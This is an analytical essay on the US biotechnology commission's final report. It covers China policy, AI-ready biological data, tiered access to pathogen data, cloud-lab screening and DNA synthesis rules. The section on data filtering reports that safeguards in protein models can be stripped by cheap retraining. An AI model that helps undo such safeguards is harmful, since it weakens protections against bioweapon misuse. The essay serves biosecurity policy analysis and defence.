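BioCentury objected that the commissioners treat biotechnology as a "zero-sum game", in which any Chinese gain is an American loss. In the report's opening scenario, researchers in Shanghai develop a drug that effectively ends cancer, and years later the Chinese government cuts off supplies during a crisis over Taiwan. The threat is serious, but the drug would have saved American lives until then, so preventing its discovery would have left Americans worse off. A better answer would be to make the drug in more than one country, which several of the commission's manufacturing recommendations would help with.

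Another criticism is that biotechnology depends on cooperation. Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin argued in ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (2022) that progress in biotechnology relies more on international networks than progress in other high-tech industries does, especially on links between the United States and China. They were responding to proposals in Congress that came before the final report, but the criticism applies to any plan that cuts those links to slow China down. The commissioners answer that the exchange has been one-sided, because China uses public biological data from around the world while closing off its own, and withheld information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a good argument for demanding fairer terms, but it doesn't show that the United States would gain more than it lost by ending the exchange.

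"China does not have a right to American research—period," the commissioners wrote, and BioCentury understood them to want to sever business and academic ties. Some of their recommendations are milder than that language, asking only for disclosure or for officials to consider new controls.

BioCentury also said that the commission had finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and pushed a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff out of government. The report must have been finished somewhat later than BioCentury thought, because it cites a presidential memorandum from February 2025. Still, the cuts strengthen the commissioners' own argument that the problem was not the country's ability to run fast but "us tripping over our own shoelaces," which slowing China would do little to fix.

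### Speeding up at home and slowing China

Almost all of the $15 billion would go to speeding up American biotechnology through research, manufacturing plants, data and training. The measures to slow China are mainly rules, which cost the government little. For example, one would bar companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using certain Chinese suppliers. Recommendations 3.3a to 3.3d aim to prevent adversaries from using or developing American biotechnology in harmful ways.

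Recommendation 3.3a covers American investment in Chinese biotechnology. The government knows little about how much there is, partly because the value of about 20 percent of deals involving American investment in China goes unreported, according to experts who spoke to NSCEB. President Biden's executive order of August 2023 directed the Treasury to restrict or monitor investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in countries of concern, but it left out biotechnology. The commissioners want Congress to make investors notify the Treasury when they invest in certain kinds of biotechnology in those countries. After a year, the Treasury would report its findings, and lawmakers could then consider screening or banning some investments. The recommendation is meant to "ensure" that American capital does not support dangerous Chinese work, but a duty to notify would not stop anyone from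 investing.

Recommendation 3.3b asks the Commerce Department to consider new export controls. Under the existing system, officials mostly decide case by case, based on who is buying an item and how they plan to use it. A buyer can lie about both or pass the item on to someone else. A country-wide control would block the sale of an item to any buyer in China. It would follow the model of the advanced chip controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 and extended a year later to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

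The commissioners admit that "biotechnology is very different" from chips. Making advanced chips requires extremely specialized equipment that only a few allied countries produce, so their governments can block access to it. Much of biotechnology's value lies in skilled people, data, intellectual property and industrial processes, which are hard to stop at a border. Some equipment is easier to control, but the commissioners expect controlling it to gain less time than chip controls did. They therefore want narrow controls, accompanied by support for the American firms affected, and they want officials to remove controls that stop working.

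Some technology has got past even the chip controls. NSCEB writes that China has struggled to produce advanced chips at scale, but one of the articles it cites is about a chip breakthrough at the Chinese company Huawei that used technology from two American suppliers. Controls on biotechnology would probably be weaker still. A short delay would matter a great deal if a single breakthrough decided the race permanently, but if progress is gradual, China would reach the same point a little later.

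Recommendation 3.3c would require the Defense Department to include biotechnology in its war games, for example by simulating an enemy with biologically enhanced soldiers. Recommendation 3.3d would have five agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, brief Congress periodically on the resources they need to analyze threats from biotechnology. Each recommendation would cost $200 million over five years. The briefings would be useful, but they fall short of the yearly risk assessment the commission's staff suggested in 2024.

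### The dangers and who causes them

The final report describes five main dangers to the United States. For each, the table lists the attacker the commissioners imagine and what they say about AI's role.

| Danger | Attacker | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| New lethal pathogens or toxins that nobody can trace | An "adversary", in a passage about both states and other groups | None stated |
| A plant disease altered to target American crops | Adversaries | None stated |
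| Microbes that eat the wood and concrete in roads, buildings and bridges | "Enemies" | Makes biotechnology more powerful, without details |
| Soldiers with genetic enhancements and brain implants | China's army or another adversary | Joins with the soldier's own intelligence |
| Loss of access to medicines | China or another adversary | None stated |

AI barely appears in this list. The commissioners say in general terms that the new form of engineering could produce powerful weapons in the wrong hands. But they do not explain how AI would help anyone make a pathogen, even though their staff had warned in 2024 about designs that could escape screening.

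The report also covers engineered pathogens less than their possible consequences warrant. Two pages under the heading "The Future of Biotechnology Could Be Catastrophic" present four scenarios: enhanced soldiers, attacks on infrastructure, attacks on farming, and medicine shortages. None is an engineered pandemic. That danger appears in a question in the executive summary and in a short passage of the introduction.

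The passage in the introduction has some historical basis, since the Soviet Union's bioweapons program was producing more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987. NSCEB also reports the State Department's assessment that Russia and North Korea have offensive bioweapons programs today, in violation of the treaty that bans them. The State Department was less certain about China, saying that some Chinese research might violate the treaty. The commissioners nevertheless gave far more space to China than to Russia and North Korea.

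The scenarios about crops and infrastructure are less detailed. The crop scenario moves from an altered plant disease to dying livestock without explaining the connection. The infrastructure scenario compares the work of concrete-eating microbes to the collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, a disaster that cost up to $4 billion, but gives no evidence that anyone could make microbes that work fast enough to be a weapon.

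Enhanced soldiers attracted more notice. Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield* (2025) listed "super soldiers" among the field's promises, along with dynamic camouflage and bacteria that detect landmines. The commissioners point to a Chinese scientist who created the first genetically modified babies in 2018, with edits intended to help them resist infection, and to Chinese research on the genetics of intelligence. But a child born from an embryo edited today would not be old enough to fight until the 2040s, long after the three-year window closes. The commissioners also say that brain-computer interfaces, which their imagined soldiers depend on, are not a primary focus of the final report.

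The danger of losing access to medicines is the most immediate and needs no new science. China has used its control of supplies before, when in late 2024 it cut off American access to gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. The commissioners cite an estimate that a complete restriction could reduce US economic output by $3.4 billion, a tiny fraction of the total, though a shortage of chemotherapy drugs would also harm patients.

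The commissioners present these dangers as what could happen "if the United States fails to act", but leading in biotechnology would help with some much more than others. It would reduce dependence on Chinese medicines but would not prevent an adversary from altering a virus, since an attacker can be skilled enough to do that without being ahead. The commissioners answer that biotechnology is "the best defense against bioweapons" because a country that has mastered it can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. This is reasonable for vaccines and treatments, as long as someone builds the defenses.

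### What the final report leaves out

NSCEB says little about misuse by individuals and small groups. The section on preventing misuse has one sentence on nonstate actors, in which the commissioners acknowledge that such actors have fewer resources than governments but call their potential to cause harm "deeply concerning". In the introduction, the commissioners predict that people will soon be able to engineer biology as easily as they use computers today. They treat this as good news and do not discuss what it would mean if some of those people wanted to hurt others. Endy raised this danger in the report that The Washington Times covered, writing that the spread of biological manufacturing could lead to a future in which "anyone, anywhere will gain the capacity to source any toxin or pathogen."

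Chatbots appear in the executive summary and the chapter on research, mainly for comparison. The commissioners mention ChatGPT to explain how biological AI models learn, to describe the coming breakthrough and, in a passage on research pauses, to criticize the government's slow response. They don't discuss whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. Their staff had considered that question in 2024, but judged the risk too confidently.

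None of the 49 recommendations places a duty on AI developers or requires anyone to test an AI model for biological risk before its release. The closest is a proposal for a federal biosafety and biosecurity office that would test "equipment and advanced tools", which might include AI models, though the commissioners do not say so. They acknowledge that policies designed to keep people away from dangerous pathogens must change now that researchers can use AI to design proteins.

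The commissioners can't have overlooked the risks of AI in biology. The commission's papers on those risks and on policy options appear in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), prepared for a workshop on AI and automated laboratories a year before the final report. The Federation of American Scientists had also signed the joint reply that asked the commission for mandatory testing, but it still supported the final report and its recommendations. Its short *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) praised the plan for a unified national strategy and its benefits for American competitiveness.

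The report's stated scope may explain the gaps. The commissioners say that they make recommendations only about biotechnology. They point out that biological threats exist without it, and they leave the full range of those threats to other bodies, such as the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. They also refer readers to the Defense Department's first review of its biodefense policy. They say their own contribution is to cover the challenges and solutions that new biotechnology brings. For example, better data and new manufacturing plants would help researchers produce medicines against biological threats.

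Although it makes sense to avoid repeating another commission's work on natural outbreaks or hospital preparedness, the statement does not explain the omission of AI models. A pathogen designed with AI is the kind of challenge that new biotechnology brings, so it falls within the scope the commissioners set for themselves.

### Detection and cooperation with China

The commissioners do recommend one defense that would be especially useful against an engineered pathogen, a "scalable and pathogen-agnostic" detection system that the Defense Department would deploy. Most tests are designed to detect a particular known germ, so they can miss one that is new or heavily altered. A pathogen-agnostic system checks for any germ, for example by sequencing all the genetic material in a wastewater sample and checking for anything unusual.

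NSCEB requests the detection system in the introduction to the section containing recommendations 3.3a to 3.3d, and presents trade and investment restrictions as a complement to it. The four recommendations cover only investment, exports, war games and intelligence. No numbered recommendation provides for the detection system, and the five-year budget has no separate line for it. The commission's main job after April 2025 was to turn its recommendations into law, so leaving detection out of them made it easier for Congress to overlook.

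Cooperation with China on safety has a similar place in the final report. One of the four principles at the front is to work with other countries, "including China where prudent", on biosafety and biosecurity standards. The commissioners write that better standards could help prevent or limit biological threats "regardless of their origin". This is the document's clearest recognition that an outbreak could harm both countries, whichever was ahead in biotechnology.

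The commissioners do not say when cooperation would be prudent or who would decide. The recommendation on international standards, 6.2a, is in a chapter about allies and partners and treats China mainly as a competitor for influence. It notes that China takes part in 200 more technical committees of the International Organization for Standardization than the United States does, and warns against letting China "dominate the conversation". None of the 49 recommendations directs American officials to talk to Chinese officials about preventing a pandemic.

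## Biological data and automated laboratories for AI

A biological AI model can learn only from what scientists have measured and recorded, and American records are poorly suited to training one. Agencies, universities and even laboratories in the same university organize their data differently, so a researcher might spend months answering a single question, according to NSCEB. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, has one of the world's most comprehensive collections of genetic data, but keeps it in separate databases that do not work well together. American natural history collections hold up to a billion specimens, most of which researchers have not used.

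The commissioners want to make biological data AI-ready, meaning in a standard, well-documented form that models can train on, and to collect much more of it. They say much less about which data should not be public, and most of what they do say concerns people's privacy.

### How the data would reach a model

Under recommendation 4.1b, NIST would first define AI-ready data. At a minimum, a dataset would have to be raw, have machine-readable descriptions, and include all of an experiment's controls and outputs. Researchers would also have to be able to combine it with other datasets and access it through software within a year of collection. Controls and failed results matter because a model trained only on successes has trouble learning what doesn't work.

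NIST would spend two years checking that the definition did not overburden researchers, then apply it to large federally funded datasets. The commissioners would put the requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rules for buying goods and services. Those rules do not cover grants, which fund most university research, so agencies would also have to add the requirement to their grant terms.

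Under recommendation 4.1a, the Energy Department would create a Web of Biological Data, a single entry point for these collections. It would connect existing databases, host new data and provide software and computing power. It would begin with federally funded data and might later add other sources. The National Science Foundation's *WOBD*, an overview of a system with the same name, cites the commission's recommendation and covers sources from raw genetic sequences to electronic health records.

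The other two recommendations would produce new data. The Interior Department would sequence the DNA of plants, animals, fungi and bacteria on public lands, starting in the national parks (4.1c). The commissioners hope this will lead to discoveries like penicillin, which a fungus makes for its own survival. The National Science Foundation would build a network of remotely run cloud labs (4.1d), which could run far more experiments than people working by hand and keep the conditions the same each time. In a fully autonomous laboratory, AI would also choose the next experiment, so the lab could produce the data needed to improve the model.

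| Recommendation | Lead agency | Phases | Controls specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1a, Web of Biological Data | Energy Department, through a national laboratory | Two years to choose the laboratory, test the system and report to Congress; then connect federally funded data | Cybersecurity and access controls from the start, with most decisions case by case |
| 4.1b, AI-ready standard | NIST | Two years to define and test; three years to put into force | Cybersecurity frameworks in the second phase; case-by-case exemptions |
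| 4.1c, public lands | Interior Department | Five parks in two years; 20 more parks; then other federal land | Rules for collecting and storing samples safely |
| 4.1d, cloud labs | National Science Foundation | Plan the network; fund at least two new laboratories; fund at least three more | None stated |

The $5 billion grand challenge in recommendation 4.3b would pay scientists to put such data to use. Agencies would break the goal of making biology "predictably engineerable" into smaller tasks and reserve part of the money to reward anyone who solved a hard one. This is a sensible way to fund research that companies are unlikely to pay for. But predicting what a genetic change will do takes much the same skill whether the organism makes a medicine or causes a disease. If the challenge succeeded, it would matter more who could get data on dangerous pathogens.

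### The National Academies' alternative

In 2023, the commission asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study AI, automation and biotechnology in defense. Their *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) recommends a national network called BioCATALYST, which would link large datasets, supercomputers and automated laboratories, much as the commissioners' plan would. The study has a narrower scope, however. It covers materials and living systems with new functions, but excludes health, agriculture and traditional biodefense.

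The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would lead BioCATALYST. The Energy Department would help build the computing hubs, and the health department and the National Science Foundation would develop the laboratories. The National Academies expected the groundwork to take three years and the full network up to ten, and declined to estimate the cost because too much depended on who joined. The commissioners instead gave the data system and the cloud labs to civilian agencies, which probably makes them easier for universities to use.

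The two plans differ most on safeguards. The National Academies would sort data by national security sensitivity, from public to classified. They would also have BioCATALYST evaluate AI models before release, assess the risks of datasets, and use the results to decide who gets access to what. Customers would have to pass "know your customer" checks, like the checks banks run on new account holders. The National Academies warned that testing models is a new science that can miss real dangers and raise false alarms, and that safeguards inside a model are brittle, especially once anyone can download it.

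The commission's advisers recommended testing models and checking users, as the joint reply had in 2024. They recommended this only for BioCATALYST, a network whose focus on materials would have left out many pathogen datasets. Still, the checks were detailed enough that the commissioners could have adapted them to the Web of Biological Data.

### What the commissioners count as sensitive

The commissioners offer three distinctions for deciding how closely to guard data in the Web of Biological Data. Human data generally need more protection than data from other organisms, and health records need more than other facts about people. Data on plants, animals and microbes are mostly public already, but some, such as farm yields or manufacturing conditions, may be commercial secrets.

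Finally, the commissioners distinguish molecular data, which describe what a biological system is, from functional data, which describe what it does. A virus's genetic sequence is molecular, while a measurement of how well it infects cells is functional. The commissioners think the two raise "fairly similar" security concerns but want "special consideration" for functional data that give key insights into biology. This is the closest the guidance comes to covering dangerous pathogen data, but it does not mention misuse or specify what the special consideration would involve.

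Recommendation 4.2a, on keeping sensitive data from China, is narrower still, defining "sensitive biological data" as data that could identify a person or group. The commissioners want Congress to question officials about two measures from 2024, an executive order on bulk transfers of Americans' personal data and a law on data brokers, and to add new powers if these fall short. They have good reason to worry about privacy, since China already uses genetic surveillance to track and control Uyghur Muslims. They also recognize that seemingly harmless data can prove sensitive. Researchers once thought that data on gut microbes revealed nothing about a person's identity, then found that it could identify the host.

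But a dataset about a virus usually does not identify anyone, so it would not count as sensitive even if it would help someone design a weapon. This is a weakness even if the only aim is to compete with China, because the recommendation would keep Americans' genomes from a Chinese military laboratory but would not stop the same laboratory from downloading American data on dangerous viruses.

### One dataset's path through the system

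A university might use federal money to measure how each of many small changes to a virus affects its behavior. An AI model trained on the results might help vaccine designers, or someone who wanted to make a more dangerous virus.

The first possible check is a review before the experiment. When the final report came out, federal policy required extra review of some research on dangerous pathogens. But that policy covered the experiment rather than the resulting data, so a study that created no dangerous organism might have passed even if its data would be valuable to a dangerous AI model.

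Next, the university would prepare its results to NIST's standard. None of the minimum requirements addresses misuse, and requiring raw, well-described data would make the dataset better for training. An official could grant an exemption, but the commissioners do not say on what grounds. Access through software need not be public, so the dataset could still require a login when it reached the Web of Biological Data.

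Access to the dataset would depend on the national laboratory running the system. The data are not human, which favors open access, but they are functional, which might earn them special consideration. Recommendation 4.2a would not apply, because the data do not identify anyone. A careful manager could restrict the dataset under the principle that safeguards should be proportionate to sensitivity, but no rule would require it. The proposed biosafety and biosecurity office might eventually write such a rule, though the commissioners do not assign it that task.

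Scientists already publish many datasets of this kind, and the commissioners would be making them easier to find, combine and train on. A central system would also make the data easier to control, because officials could apply one rule at a single point of entry instead of persuading hundreds of laboratories. The joint reply had asked for controls on such data a year before the final report, so the commissioners had time to write a rule.

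### Restricting a small share of pathogen data

The most detailed proposal for such a rule came ten months after the final report. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much they might help a model do something dangerous. The vast majority would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. More than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

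| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Officials must approve the use |
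| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known ones | Screening in advance |

If the virus in the university's study infects people, the dataset would probably fall under level 3 or 4, and the university could not post it publicly. Qualified scientists could still run their programs on the data inside a secure computing system, and only results that passed a check could leave. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models.

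Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. These protections are a response to problems at NIH, where scientists have waited months for access to genetic data and found some decisions arbitrary. The rules would also cover privately funded research, which many federal safety policies do not.

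Other proposals take a similar approach. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), on work at the research organization RAND, describes a plan to build "biodata factories" while restricting the most easily misused datasets to legitimate scientists. This would fit the commissioners' ambitions well, since they could keep their data program and add a few access restrictions. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative also favors tiered access, but says it is still unclear how much data the tiers would need to cover. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarizes another report from her organization, which proposes tiers for the AI tools themselves. This works while a developer controls the model, but once anyone can download it, restricting the data is one of the few options left.

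A blogger at the University of Virginia considered how the data levels would have applied in the early months of COVID-19. Scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers chose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that many of the early studies would have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to recognize COVID-19 as one before anyone knew how serious it was. The objection is strong because even a short delay might have led to many more deaths. An exception that began automatically when doctors reported a new human disease would address much of this objection, but false alarms would lead to the release of some dangerous data.

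The National Academies' 2025 study of AI in the life sciences raises a more basic objection. Its committee thought nobody could identify in advance the data points that teach a model to make risky predictions but not useful ones. Developers would instead have to exclude large amounts of data, but the best models train on all available data.

### Does withholding the data work?

The developers of two prominent biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, have already removed many viral sequences from the models' training data, and both models did worse on tests involving viruses. Neither case shows how long the protection lasts. Other researchers later improved Evo 2's predictions by training it on some of the missing data, but they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so they could not tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

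Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared protein models trained with and without viral data in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on a full public database and others on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. They then tested how well the models filled in hidden parts of a protein, predicted the effects of mutations, and identified which parts of a folded protein touch.

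Filtering viral proteins out of the training data worked, especially for larger models. Unfiltered models became much better at predicting mutations in viral proteins as they grew from smallest to largest. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36 percent of that gain, with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins, they made 99 percent of the unfiltered models' gain, so the filtering had almost no effect on performance there.

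In the 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1 percent of the database, reduced performance on viral proteins nearly two-thirds as much as removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. This partly answers the National Academies' objection, since developers may not need to discard large amounts of data. However, most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and for mutations it was the only family in which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that performance fell at all.

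The protection was also cheap to remove. Training the filtered models on the missing sequences restored average performance almost completely, for less than $80 of computing time even at the largest size. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much bigger models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues similarly removed text on dangerous biology from a chatbot-style model's training data, and the model resisted retraining far longer than models with other safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could still undo the protection for less than $100.

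These low prices depend on the data being easy to get, as viral protein sequences are. Maiwald and colleagues therefore see their results as encouraging for controls on data. Their models needed sequences from a particular viral family to do well on it, and sequences from other families were not enough. Aaron Maiwald and his co-author Oliver Crook also helped write the data-level proposal, but the result follows fairly directly from the experiment.

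The experiment gives less support to the proposal itself. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, so the public sequences that restored these models would remain public. Their proposal depends on future measurements of how viruses behave being much more useful to a dangerous model than the sequences already available. That is plausible, but the experiment mainly tested sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins recovered between a third and two-thirds of the lost ability to predict viral mutations, depending on the test, and none of the proposed levels would restrict those measurements.

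*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for models trained on DNA and RNA, also found that one model classified viruses well although its training data contained no viral sequences, perhaps because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of old viruses. Classifying a virus is much easier than designing a more harmful one, so this is only limited evidence that withholding viral data fails as a safeguard. The study found that models trained on a wide range of viruses generally outperformed much larger ones that were not.

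None of these tests measured whether a model could help someone cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and data, used a single design that is relatively weak on viruses, and tried only one way of undoing the filter. The evidence supports restricting the most dangerous new data as one layer of protection, but not relying on developers to leave the data out of models that anyone can download. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, reaches a similar view because biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

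American restrictions would also do little if scientists elsewhere published the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their framework needs every country with major biology laboratories, which would have to include China, to adopt similar rules. The commissioners' principle of cooperating with China on biosecurity could cover an agreement on these rules, but their data recommendations treat China only as a country to exclude.

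### Screening customers at cloud labs

It is easier to control what customers do with a cloud lab than with a database, because the lab carries out the work itself and can refuse a suspicious order. The commissioners left out the checks on customers and samples requested in the joint reply, although their planning phase would be an obvious time to design these checks.

Checking the experiment is difficult. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that keyword filters and scans of a model's output are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do and new threats may not resemble anything on a list. They propose three tiers of customer checks for biological AI tools, adapted from the rules banks use against money laundering. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory that receives an unfamiliar sample. Its staff may learn more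 from confirming that the customer works at a real institution and has a good reason to study the sample than from examining the sequence.

Such checks would do little against a trusted scientist with bad intentions or a thief using a scientist's account. They could also shut out independent researchers and new companies, two of the groups a public network should help. A laboratory would therefore still need to review the work itself. Reviewing each step separately may not be enough, because a harmful experiment can consist of steps that each look ordinary. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes software that maps a whole experiment before comparing it with safety rules. The software is a hackathon prototype, so it shows that the idea is feasible but not that it would catch a determined attacker.

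Much less evidence exists about customer screening than about data filtering. A useful trial would mix harmless imitations of suspicious orders in with real ones, then count how many of the fakes the staff caught and how many honest customers they delayed. The National Science Foundation could run such a trial at the first two new laboratories before paying for the next three.

Remote access also weakens export controls, because a customer abroad can use a machine in the United States without importing it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, recommended that European Union governments and the Australia Group give cloud lab companies guidance and contact them directly. The Australia Group's members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. In recommendation 4.1d, the commissioners want officials to consider blocking sales of some biotechnology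 equipment to China, but they do not say whether a customer in China could rent time on the same equipment.

AI agents make it harder for a laboratory to know who its customer is. An agent can already connect a chatbot to biological databases, laboratory machines and design software. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that such a system needs safeguards beyond those in the underlying model. If an agent places an order, the laboratory could hold a verified person responsible for it and require that person to approve any work with pathogens. This would slow only a small share of an autonomous laboratory's experiments, and only slightly.

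## The proposed federal office for biosafety and biosecurity

The commissioners left most decisions about dangerous data and about cloud lab customers to whoever would run those systems. Their one large proposal for preventing harm is recommendation 4.4a, under which Congress "must direct the Executive Branch" to advance safe, secure and responsible biotechnology. That wording is very broad, but the commissioners describe "one solution", a new entity in the Commerce Department that would take over safety programs from several agencies, enforce gene synthesis screening and fund research on better safeguards.

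### Blunt tools and slow agencies

NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, a short section of the final report, makes the case for the office. It argues that the government depends on two blunt tools, moratoriums and lists of hazardous organisms. A moratorium stops a whole line of research, including projects that pose no danger. A list works well only for hazards that someone has already recognized. The main list belongs to the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. A scientist who uses AI to design a protein unlike anything on the list can easily conclude that the rules don't apply. The White House has since moved away from lists for some research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a July 2026 policy based instead on the likely consequences of an experiment.

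The commissioners add that the government rarely checks whether its tools work. It is hard to tell which precautions prevent laboratory accidents when their causes are unknown. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a Texas A&M University paper the commissioners cite, describes a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 laboratory-acquired infections in which the immediate cause of 80 percent could not be found. In a newer review of 309 infections, only 9 percent were unexplained, but scientists are more likely to publish the cases they understand.

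Another complaint is that too many agencies share oversight. Inspectors from different offices visit the same laboratory on different schedules and ask the same questions. Snyder and colleagues counted at least eight programs with a core role in biosafety and biosecurity, yet some high-risk work in privately funded laboratories gets no federal oversight. The commissioners also found that many of the responsible agencies consider oversight peripheral to their main missions.

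The final report correctly states that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on gene synthesis screening. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and finalized the revision in 2023. The industry updated its own standards in 2017, but DNA synthesis changed a great deal between 2010 and 2023.

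The delay is better evidence that agencies neglect peripheral missions than that oversight is fragmented, because a single department, Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for updating the guidance. Sam Weiss Evans, who led the commission's work on biosecurity, said in a 2026 talk that officials had to fight their superiors to keep basic oversight in place and had no dedicated funding for it, according to CSPO's *Advisor*. A new office would therefore need its own money and deadlines at least as much as it needed other agencies' programs.

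### The call to pause AI

The commissioners give two examples of calls for a moratorium. In the early days of genetic engineering, researchers called for a pause in their own work and then spent years designing oversight with the government. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a pause on large AI experiments in an open letter. The commissioners write that many industry leaders demanded such a pause, and they quote the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity".

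The commissioners use the letter mainly to show that the government reacts late. ChatGPT came out in the fall of 2022, but the government took a year to create the AI Safety Institute at NIST, and lawmakers were still working out how to legislate when the final report appeared. They say this slow response lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee a technology that could transform society.

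The commissioners then argue that innovators who suddenly have to "hit the brakes" waste time and money and lose the public's trust. The AI letter is poor evidence for this, because no leading AI company paused. Genetic engineers did pause, and, as the commissioners say elsewhere, the United States went on to dominate biotechnology for decades. That history suggests that a pause can be worthwhile if people use the time to write good rules.

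The commissioners use the letter as a lesson in how to govern biotechnology, which "has not yet reached its ChatGPT moment," leaving time to prepare. They do not discuss whether the letter's signers were right about the danger or whether AI developers should have slowed down.

The passage ends, unexpectedly, by using competition with China as a reason to do more work on safety. The commissioners write that because of China's rapid advances, the United States cannot let its work on better safety rules proceed "in stops and starts." The reasoning is sound, since people worried about a technology are more likely to demand a complete stop if the government has no narrower way to respond. It would apply just as well to testing AI models, which the commissioners did not recommend.

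### What the office would do

The office's first function is to find new risks and weaknesses in the existing rules. It would test equipment and "advanced tools" in a laboratory, hold regular forums and run a channel for whistleblowers. It would also set up a no-fault system for scientists to report possible dangers without fear of punishment. Snyder and colleagues cite the case of the researcher Thomas Butler to explain why scientists might be afraid to report. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2003 after he failed to account for 30 vials of plague bacteria, and many of Butler's colleagues considered the case grossly unfair.

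The office's second function is to pay for new safety tools. It would work like the government's advanced research agencies, which fund risky ideas in the hope of solving hard problems quickly. It might fund equipment with built-in safeguards, or better ways for a biosafety officer to handle a project that no existing policy covers. It could also test a new tool or rule with a small group of companies and laboratories before applying it widely.

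Third, the office would spread good practice by giving funding agencies common standards and helping to train staff. Training is a weakness. Snyder and colleagues cite a survey in which only 41 percent of responding life scientists knew what "dual use" meant in their field.

The office would get its power to compel compliance from its fourth function, consolidating and enforcing the rules. It would immediately take over and modernize the Select Agent Program and enforce gene synthesis screening, then update other policies over time. It would also license every laboratory at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest containment levels, and accredit biosafety and biosecurity staff. Licensing could cover private laboratories that funding conditions do not, which makes it one of the most important safety measures in the final report.

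The commissioners give two lines to the last function, working with other countries. The office would improve international standards and share information and technical advances. The commissioners do not name any countries or suggest an agreement for the office to seek.

The first and fourth functions could conflict, because a scientist may not want to report a mistake to the office that can take away the laboratory's license. In aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential safety reports so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to their regulator. Snyder and colleagues would likewise separate the staff who give technical help from those who enforce the rules. The commissioners do not mention such a division, though they could easily add one.

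### One suspicious DNA order

Suppose a small company orders a piece of DNA that matches part of a dangerous virus. The company has a plausible name and address but no record of working on viruses.

When the final report came out, HHS guidance called for DNA makers to check both the sequence and the customer, but makers could ignore it. The commissioners call the rules voluntary, which is true for makers but not for all buyers. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the preparedness office at HHS, explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. This condition would not apply to a small company using its own money.

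Even a careful DNA maker might not report a suspicious order. NSCEB's staff paper *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) states that makers set their own thresholds for reporting, and that many set them "so high that few reports happen."

The White House replaced the framework on November 5, 2026, and the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Buyers with federal life sciences funding must use certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, must be checked with NIST-verified software, and flagged orders must be reported to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be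 barred from receiving more for up to five years.

All this would probably catch the order if the small company had a federal grant. If it used private money and chose a supplier with only private customers, nobody would have to check anything. Other gaps remain even for federally funded buyers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy covers new benchtop synthesizers but not the many already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes both objections.

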